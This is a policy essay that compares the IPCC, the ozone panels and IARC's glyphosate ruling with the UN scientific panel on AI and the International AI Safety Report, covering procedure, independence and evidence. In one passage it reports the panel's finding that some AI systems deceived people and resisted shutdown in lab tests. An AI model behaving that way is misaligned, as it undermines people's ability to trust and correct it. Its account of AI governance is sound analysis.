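Control over the schedule gives governments another way to influence an assessment. Since 2024, they have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the current cycle, although the authors are already drafting them. Many countries want all three in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement meant to inform new national targets. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change after the stocktake. China has also argued for a longer timetable (Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*).

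These governments say that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. The argument has some merit, since few developing countries can now participate fully. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so publishing in 2028 would require an unusually tight schedule. Even the fastest of the four options under discussion would deliver two of the three reports after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. But a major oil exporter also benefits if a report on cutting emissions arrives too late to influence national targets, and it can delay the report without disputing the science.

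The sixth attempt to set dates for the IPCC's seventh assessment failed in Addis Ababa in October 2026, leaving the IPCC without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on the budget on 4 December but put off the timetable talks until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

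The American withdrawal, which President Trump announced in January 2026, has made the funding problem worse. By March it had put the budget under significant pressure (Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026)). American delegates had approved every summary in the previous assessment, which ended under Joe Biden, but that did not stop a later government from leaving. No new scientific error had come to light that would explain the decision.

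### The ozone panels

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They did so before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later told the US Senate that the treaty had imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were still theoretical (Benedick (2005)).

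Because the evidence was incomplete, the negotiators required the treaty's members to review its controls at least every four years, using the findings of expert panels. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of more ultraviolet light, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Governments choose the policy after the panels report, but they do not edit the reports line by line. They can vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, and the vote binds every member without a new treaty. By Benedick's count, the list grew from eight chemicals to more than 90.

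The technology panel does much of its work through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting. Many members are engineers whose employers make or use the chemicals. They serve as individuals and have to disclose their interests. The panel includes them because much of what it needs to know is unpublished. For example, someone who designs compressors might be able to say whether one will survive five years with a different fluid in it, which an atmospheric chemist cannot.

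The danger is that these engineers will report that nothing can replace their employer's product. Companies' differing interests offer some protection. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, hoped to sell new chemicals to the electronics industry. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how electronics companies instead learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to avoid cleaning them. A committee that included only producers might never have learned that this was possible. Rival interests do not always solve the problem, though. The committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, struggled for years to agree on whether farmers had workable alternatives.

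The treaty also shows that a warning can still be tested, at least in part, after people heed it. If CFCs were destroying ozone, phasing them out should gradually reduce the chlorine in the stratosphere and allow the ozone to recover. Scientists have since measured the falling chlorine and the first signs of recovery. Anyone with the right instruments could check this evidence of success, whereas a prevented epidemic may not leave evidence that can be checked in this way.

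### DuPont's reversal

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and almost a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It helped fund that research, warned that hasty regulation would harm industries employing 200,000 Americans, and in 1980 helped organise a lobbying group against further controls. When the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding its own work on substitutes.

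British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont then backed international limits and supported the Montreal Protocol, but it still opposed a rapid phase-out. *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, reports that the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts.

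Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel published its main conclusions. NASA had organised the panel, which was separate from the treaty's own panels, to re-examine satellite and ground-station measurements. It found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Models had predicted losses like these only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that senior management agreed in less than a week to a complete phase-out. DuPont announced it on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter.

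DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, and one of them testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think that the important decision came in 1986 and that money had a lot to do with it. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them, but customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs were still available, so only regulation could create the market. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred an international treaty that would bind its European rivals too.

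This explains why DuPont could afford to accept the finding, but it explains the timing less well. The price of substitutes did not change between 4 and 24 March, and before then DuPont had wanted a transition lasting 20 to 30 years. The evidence did change, but it also made faster regulation more likely, and DuPont's managers knew that. Nobody can now tell how much they were influenced by their belief in the finding and how much by their belief that governments would act on it.

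DuPont's later behaviour gives more support to the financial explanation. It planned to replace up to 40% of CFC demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, and it argued against strict limits on them. In January 1990, it testified that ending CFC production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. By 1991, when there was more evidence and its substitutes were further developed, it was urging the US government to move faster. DuPont's enthusiasm for regulation clearly depended on its commercial plans, although its resistance to limits on HCFCs does not prove that it ignored science, because the scientific case against them was weaker.

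Most plausibly, the profits from substitutes made a phase-out acceptable to DuPont, and the panel's finding brought it forward. Even then, DuPont was not strictly deferring to the panel, because one of its own atmospheric scientists, McFarland, had sat on it and could tell managers who trusted him that the finding was right. A lab might similarly find an adverse ruling easier to believe if one of its own scientists had sat on the panel. But it would lack DuPont's financial reason to agree unless it had a safer model to sell and expected regulators to restrict the dangerous one everywhere.

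### Speed

Both systems had time to work. Fourteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and DuPont's announcement, and CFCs did not change in that time. Carbon dioxide has not changed since the IPCC's first report in 1990 either, so an old finding about it can remain useful for decades. But leading AI labs release new models within months of one another, so a finding about one model may not apply to the next.

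*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that IPCC assessment cycles last six to seven years. The UN's AI panel, whose reports do not need governments' approval, must publish every year and can issue shorter briefs in between. The IPCC is slow partly because it has so much research to cover, but also because careful review takes time. Its rules normally require at least six weeks for experts to comment on the first draft and eight weeks for the second round. Those two rounds take more than three months before anyone starts on the final text, which is long enough for a lab to replace the model under review. The approval session, where arguments can run all night, usually takes only about a week.

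The Ozone Trends Panel is a better comparison for a dispute over one AI system, because it had a narrow question and worked mostly with existing measurements. Its work still took about a year and a half.

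## The cancer agency's ruling on glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, rules on whether substances can cause cancer. It spends about a year preparing each ruling, somewhat less time than the Ozone Trends Panel took. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". By May 2016, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and a joint meeting of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had both reached much more reassuring conclusions. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, attacked IARC, and more than 100,000 people sued Monsanto.

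### How IARC classifies a substance

IARC's current rules (IARC, 2019) match those of 2015 on the points below. IARC recruits a working group of scientists, most of whom have published on the substance or on cancer, and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. Someone with a conflict but essential knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist", who joins the discussion but does not interpret the cancer data or help decide the ruling. Companies can send observers. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the names of all participants and a summary of their interests. WHO refused to do this for its H1N1 committee in 2009.

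The group generally considers only studies that anyone can read. It meets for about eight days and rates three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies in laboratory animals, and research on how the substance might cause cancer. It then uses the ratings to place the substance in one of four categories.

| Category | Label | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
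| Group 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism | Glyphosate, red meat |
| Group 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Aspartame |
| Group 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | Coffee |

The categories rank the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not the size of the risk. Smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, but smoking makes lung cancer at least 15 times as likely, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. "Probably" also doesn't correspond to a number, unlike "likely" in the climate panel's reports, and few readers would guess either of these things from the labels.

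IARC's working group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, based on studies linking it to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. "Limited" meant that a causal link was credible but that chance or bias could also explain the results. The group found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it could damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells.

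### Why other experts disagreed

A popular explanation of the dispute is that IARC assessed hazard and everyone else assessed risk. This fits the joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization meeting, which concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet but did not rule out that very high doses could cause cancer in mice. The gap between hazard and risk can be large. EFSA estimated that Europeans' long-term intake from food was about 0.6% of an acceptable daily limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Some of the mice whose tumours concerned IARC received 1,000 milligrams per kilogram every day, more than 300,000 times the estimated European intake. Someone could accept both rulings, but neither the mouse studies nor average dietary intake is much help in judging the risk to farmworkers who spray glyphosate for a living.

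But EFSA also assessed the hazard, and in November 2015 it concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) compared EFSA's assessment with IARC's in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for EFSA and the German institute that had prepared its assessment, so they were defending their own side, but they acknowledged that the European definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence were the same as IARC's. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, the report of a scientific workshop, concludes that the distinction between hazard and risk was not a main reason the two agencies disagreed.

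The two bodies disagreed partly because they had different evidence. They used the same studies of people, but almost all the animal studies came from companies seeking approval for their products. EFSA had the full reports, while IARC had to rely on summaries regulators had published in 1993 and 2004, and so missed five newer studies that EFSA considered valid. The two bodies also defined the substance differently. IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while EFSA left the other ingredients, some of which may be more toxic, for separate assessment. The workshop did not think this difference mattered much either.

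The bodies also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. In one study, researchers fed glyphosate to male mice in four groups of 50. None of the mice in the control, low-dose or middle-dose groups developed a particular cancer of the blood vessels, but four in the high-dose group did. There are two common ways to test whether this was chance:

- A pairwise test compares the high-dose group with the control group. If four tumours occurred at random among those 100 mice, all four would be in the high-dose group about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, this is not significant.
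- A trend test asks whether tumours increase with dose across all the groups. If four tumours occurred at random among all 200 mice, they would all be in the high-dose group only about 0.4% of the time, which is highly significant.

IARC gave weight to the trend. EFSA discounted it, partly because the pairwise test was not significant and partly because four cases were within the range the laboratory had seen in untreated mice. EFSA also checked for consistency with the other three mouse studies. In those studies, groups on roughly 800 milligrams had at most one case each. Of the two groups that received more than 4,000 milligrams, one had two cases and the other had none.

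Both approaches have merit. If researchers check many kinds of tumour in both sexes across a dozen studies, some trends will appear by chance. But requiring both tests to be significant makes it easier to miss a real carcinogen. The workshop report points out that the guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which agreed with EFSA, treat a significant result in either test as enough to rule out chance. In 2022, a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's latest conclusion on glyphosate and cancer, partly because the agency had not followed those guidelines.

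The newer studies didn't settle the argument either. According to *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, a paper by critics of the regulators, seven of the 12 animal studies available to the European authorities showed an increase in tumours. Tarazona and colleagues attribute the increases to chance or to doses so high that they made the animals ill. So IARC disagreed with the joint meeting mostly because the two were answering different questions, but it probably disagreed with EFSA more because they weighed the evidence differently than because of the additional studies.

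### Openness against completeness

On the procedural account, IARC deserved more deference than EFSA. Its members' names were public, and outsiders could read its evidence. EFSA relied on confidential company reports, and some of its reviewers did not disclose their names or financial interests, a criticism made in *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides*. The German institute also took much of its literature review from a group of glyphosate manufacturers, though it said it had checked the material. In 2019, an EU court ordered EFSA to release more of the company studies.

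IARC's openness had a drawback, because its working group could not use unpublished results. The group's chair, the epidemiologist Aaron Blair, was involved in a large American study of farmers that had found no clear link between glyphosate and lymphoma but had not yet been published. Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, notes that Blair reportedly said these results would have altered IARC's analysis. A 2019 analysis led by Luoping Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, combined the farmers' study, published in 2018, with earlier studies and still found a 41% higher risk of lymphoma among the most heavily exposed people. The missing data might have changed the ruling, but they would not have shown that glyphosate was safe.

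Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union all concluded that glyphosate was not carcinogenic, as the US Supreme Court later noted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used many of the same company studies and similar methods. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* reports that only about 1% of the industry's tests for genetic damage were positive. About 70% of the published tests that IARC reviewed were positive, according to Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who was also a paid expert witness against Monsanto. Journals may prefer positive results and companies may prefer negative ones, so neither IARC nor the regulators could be confident that they had a representative sample.

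### Monsanto's campaign

Monsanto called the 2015 ruling "junk science" and accused IARC of choosing its data selectively, according to an investigation on the European Press Prize website. But IARC (2017) noted that the company's own observer had told the media that the meeting had followed IARC's procedures. Industry lawyers later sent the working group's members letters demanding drafts and other documents, in a campaign that IARC (2017) called reminiscent of the tobacco industry's tactics. Republicans in the US House of Representatives also questioned IARC's work.

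Some of the criticism concerned Christopher Portier, an American statistician who attended the meeting as an invited specialist and soon afterwards began advising lawyers suing Monsanto. He had also chaired the group that recommended topics for IARC to review. IARC's director told members of Congress that Portier had not drafted text about cancer data or taken part in the evaluation. That is a good answer to the charge that he decided the result, but his consulting work made it easy for IARC's opponents to question the agency's independence.

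Monsanto had a much larger conflict of interest, which it tried to hide. In 2000, three scientists published a review concluding that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at normal levels of exposure. Emails released in the lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of it. In February 2015, shortly before the IARC meeting, one employee proposed that the company write sections of a new paper for outside experts, who would "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and said Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way (California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe*).

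The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor said the authors had relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term research, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and other toxicologists called for the journal to reverse its decision. The retraction does not invalidate the animal studies, which regulators can assess from the original reports, but it is a good reason to distrust reassuring papers whose authorship and funding are unclear. The EPA said its next assessment would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

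IARC kept its classification through the campaign, and more than 120 scientists signed a defence of its methods (LSHTM's *Independent, rigorous, vilified*). The European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and 2023 despite the classification.

### From a classification to the courts

IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, but its ruling had expensive consequences. In 2018, a California jury ordered Monsanto to pay $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with lymphoma, and in 2019 another ordered it to pay more than $2 billion to a couple. Judges later cut the awards to about $20 million and $87 million, and Monsanto won many later trials. The jurors had heard about IARC's classification, but they had also seen Monsanto's emails, and they awarded much of the money to punish the company's conduct. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had spent about $11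 billion on settlements by 2026, according to ABA Journal.

California law also gives some IARC classifications legal effect. The state must keep a list of chemicals that cause cancer, and businesses that expose people to them must usually provide a warning. Those classifications put a chemical on the list automatically, so California added glyphosate in 2017. Monsanto objected that the state had handed its lawmaking to a foreign body, but state courts upheld the listing. California then set a daily exposure below which companies would not need to provide a warning, in effect adding a risk assessment to IARC's hazard finding.

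The warning would have told customers that glyphosate was "known to the state of California to cause cancer", a much stronger claim than IARC had made. A federal judge blocked the requirement in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the state could not force companies to express such a disputed view. The trigger had worked as its drafters intended, but it turned IARC's judgment about the strength of the evidence into a statement of fact.

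In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled on a different warning dispute. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed lymphoma, had won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. Legal Planet's *Roundup at the Supreme Court* (2026) says the claim was based largely on IARC's ruling. Seven of the nine justices sided with Monsanto. Federal law prohibits states from requiring pesticide labels that differ from those the EPA has approved, and the EPA had approved Roundup without a cancer warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the decision left Durnell without a remedy.

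The Court ruled for Bayer because Congress had given the EPA the power to decide what the label said. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether IARC had better scientists than the EPA. Despite this victory, Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades under a settlement that a court approved in November 2026 (Associated Press' *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (2026)).

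### Capability findings as hazard findings

A finding that an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen is a hazard finding, like IARC's. Most readers will take it to mean that the product on sale is dangerous unless the body that issues it prominently says otherwise. IARC's rules call the distinction between hazard and risk fundamental, but until 2019 the series containing its rulings had "Carcinogenic Risks" in its title.

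An AI body could state the distinction in the ruling itself, for example by writing, "Without its safety filters, this model can help novices complete these laboratory tasks. We have not assessed the version on sale." It should also report the strength of its evidence separately from the size of the effect. Otherwise, people will confuse strong evidence that a model helps slightly with weak evidence that it helps a lot.

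An AI model's safeguards can fail as soon as someone publishes a way around them. A ruling based on those safeguards would then be out of date, but a hazard finding would still hold, and governments could learn from it what they were now exposed to. The lab might reply that a body should assess only the product, since nobody can buy the unfiltered version. That request would be reasonable for a pesticide, because people's exposure usually changes slowly.

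But IARC and EFSA also disagreed about the hazard itself, so clear wording would not have prevented their dispute. An AI body would also find it hard to copy IARC's rule on published evidence, because labs hold most of the relevant test results. IARC now invites pesticide companies to make unpublished studies public before a meeting so that its experts can use them. A lab could likewise publish many of its results, but not those that would help someone make a weapon.

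## The UN scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report

Two international groups of scientists already assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the IPCC, both groups review other people's research. Neither tests models itself or can make a lab hand over its results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. In February 2026 the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, declined to support either.

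### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The countries there agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, which came out in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in Delhi.

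Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which about 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Members can put their disagreement on record. Ireland's nominee did so in the interim report, objecting that its language might make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

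The report's standing therefore comes mostly from its authors' expertise, with some support from the governments that nominate advisers. It has no treaty or vote behind it, so a government can leave by not backing the next edition. The United States backed the 2025 report, which was mostly written while Joe Biden was president. According to *TIME*, the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final text. The chair and the method had hardly changed, so the new American government is a better explanation for the reversal than anything the scientists did, as with WHO and the IPCC.

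### How governments created the UN panel

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary advisory body, which proposed a permanent scientific panel. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss how to respond to the panel's findings.

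The negotiators disagreed about how close governments should be to the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the argument in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on how to run itself and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Negotiators widely agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role to practical support, because UN agencies compete with one another for money and mandates.

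Member states could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution establishing the UN panel did not specify how the panel's rules would be set. At the IPCC, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval. The UN panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to devise the panel's rules while it was writing its first report.

An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres proposed 40 people, with no more than two from any country, and considered their expertise, discipline, sex and region as well as governments' nominations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from 37 countries, including two each from the United States, China and Germany. Members serve for three years, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), and they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist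 Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 UN countries abstained or did not vote. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

The American delegate argued that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate, according to the Associated Press. This objection is a problem for the procedural account because the United States had been able to take part in the negotiations, had let the resolution through six months earlier, and had as many citizens on the panel as China. A fair procedure means little to a government that thinks the institution should not deal with the subject. The objection is partly misdirected, since the panel has no power to govern, but the panel's reports do inform a meeting about governance.

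Expertise explains the vote a little better. Guterres said the panel would let all governments take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity" (Euronews, 2026). This is most valuable to governments with few experts of their own, and the United States has more experts than any other country. But China also has many, and it voted for the panel.

### Findings without recommendations

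The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", meaning they should help governments decide without telling them what to do. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. According to the United Nations, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", so no government can hold up a sentence as Saudi Arabia has at the IPCC.

At the launch of the preliminary report in July, Bengio said that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to separate science from policy. He argued that facts and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the facts. Ressa added that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila (United Nations).

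Many governments had wanted the panel to make recommendations. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the panel's first session with the General Assembly, in June. The main group of developing countries asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations. China hoped for practical, actionable recommendations but also asked the panel to stay scientifically neutral. India warned the panel not to prescribe policy, and the United States did not speak. Bengio replied that the panel would make no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

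A journalist at the launch raised the good objection that the IPCC also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago, that this didn't work, and that many of its experts have since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists remain free to campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do. This arrangement keeps recommendations out of the report, but people may still associate the report with its co-chairs' campaigning. Ressa told the General Assembly that the window to act was open and that acting was "what we are asking you to do". An official who already opposed the panel could easily cite this as evidence that the panel has a political agenda.

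Another journalist asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Only the night before, the US government had lifted a June order requiring Anthropic, a leading American lab, to disable two of its models worldwide. Bengio again said that recommendations were not the panel's role. But the panel's mandate would allow it to make a finding about whether a particular model was dangerous, which would have been useful to governments that had just watched the United States impose a ban and then reverse it.

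### How the panel reached agreement

The members divided themselves into seven working groups on subjects they had chosen together, such as the science of AI, its economic effects, and security. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions between weekly meetings of the whole panel.

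At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members considered what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion threatened to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off, and that the report would record any refusal. Nobody refused. Bengio told the General Assembly that this process prevents one member from vetoing what most of the others think.

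The members still tried to agree on as much as possible, and Ressa acknowledged that this had a drawback. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, she said, "you build toward the center", and readers would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A minimum that scientists from Russia, China, Iran, Israel and the United States all accept is hard to dismiss as one country's opinion. It is less useful when specialists disagree. For instance, the 40 members might agree only that studies conflict on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory.

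The IPCC's scales for confidence and probability would help with this, because members who can't agree that something is true may still agree on how strong the evidence is. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, recommends that the panel adopt this kind of language. Ressa had promised in June that dissent would stay visible, but the paper points out that the panel's report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so readers can't tell which points were disputed or why.

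### What the preliminary report concluded

The panel wrote the report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. At the launch, Ressa summarized the findings in three points.

The first was that progress is not slowing. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The report's figures ran only to May, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago.

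She also said that power is becoming concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15%, and everyone else has 10%. American institutions produced 59 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these notable models.

No known technique ensures that AI systems will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some have deceived people and resisted being shut down. Companies that hold back risky models decide for themselves how much risk is too much, without a standard test or outside check.

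The panel was more cautious about jobs, the wider economy and the environment, where it said the evidence did not support confident conclusions. It also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to decide well, but strong evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm.

Some of these findings require more trust from readers than others. Anyone with the data can check the shares of computing power, but the warning about control is harder to assess. In the UN announcement, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone could agree with this and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely. The statement puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is safe. That may well be right, but deciding who should bear the burden is partly a policy decision.

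### Who employs the members and who pays

Oweke doubts that the panel can be free of industry influence, because four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). His count leaves out members with ties to companies in other countries. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models. Jian Wang founded the cloud computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba, though he now runs a research laboratory.

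Four people can't outvote 36, but members drafted the text in small groups and tried to reach consensus, so one persistent person could have more influence than a single vote would give them. Industry members can be useful, though, as company engineers were on the ozone panels. The main conclusions also show little sign of industry capture, since they emphasise concentrated power and weak safeguards, which a company trying to shape the report would be unlikely to choose.

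The problem would be more serious if the panel had to judge a particular model made by Google or Meta. IARC would let an expert with such a conflict join the discussion but not help decide the ruling. The UN panel requires members to disclose their interests. Ressa told the General Assembly that disclosure was continuous, that access to documents and meetings was strictly limited, and that members raised concerns about undue influence with one another. These measures protect members from lobbying but do much less to reassure outsiders, who can't see the declarations or what anyone did about them.

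Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. They object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust, and they make five demands:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including what counts as consensus.
2. Publish records of how the panel wrote the report, such as meeting summaries and its responses to comments from experts.
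3. Present competing scientific views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish every member's interests and the size and conditions of every donation, and create a standing committee with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.
5. Pool donations so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientists from the secretariat.

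They think the panel can meet the first three demands itself, while the last two depend on governments and the UN. The second is the most debatable, because scientists may speak less freely if they expect governments to read what they said. The IPCC compromises by publishing drafts, comments and replies instead of a record of every conversation. Tucker and colleagues note that other bodies handle declarations of interests differently. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a database, whereas the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. A public database would be better for a panel whose members work for the companies it studies.

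The money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's report names these donors without giving amounts or conditions. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. They and their publisher disclosed both connections beneath the article.

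In September, the British news outlet Byline Times made a more serious accusation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs whose work it assesses. The headline presents the UN's response as an admission. A connection through a donor is usually weaker than a salary from a lab, and it would not by itself show that anyone had changed a finding. But undisclosed ties can still do damage, as they did to WHO over H1N1. If the panel had already published members' declarations and the terms of its donations, readers could have checked the accusation themselves.

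Critics have also questioned the panel's independence from governments and the UN. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The UN says on its website that nobody reviews or approves the findings, which answers this concern, though such a statement is easier to change than a formal rule. The secretariat's independence is harder to establish. Oweke says governments did not want the UN's digital technology office, which has policy aims of its own, to serve as the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

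### Whose evidence the panel uses

The panel warns that labs run many of the safety tests on their own models. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from those labs and from organisations close to them, and that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this.

One example is a section on dangerous hacking abilities, which discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that the section's claims about the model rest on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme. Mozilla's account is stronger evidence than this suggests, because a software maker can tell whether a flaw in its own product is real. But Anthropic chose its partners, and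 neither company had much reason to publicise disappointing results.

Ressa had partly answered this criticism at the launch. She said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share". She wanted independent evaluators to have access that protects users' privacy, and Bengio called for more public money for research outside the companies. They are right that a panel without access must often choose between a company's evidence and none. It could still tell readers which claims come only from a developer, which outsiders have replicated, and which nobody outside the company could check. This would take little extra time, and a sceptical government could then decide how much to discount each claim.

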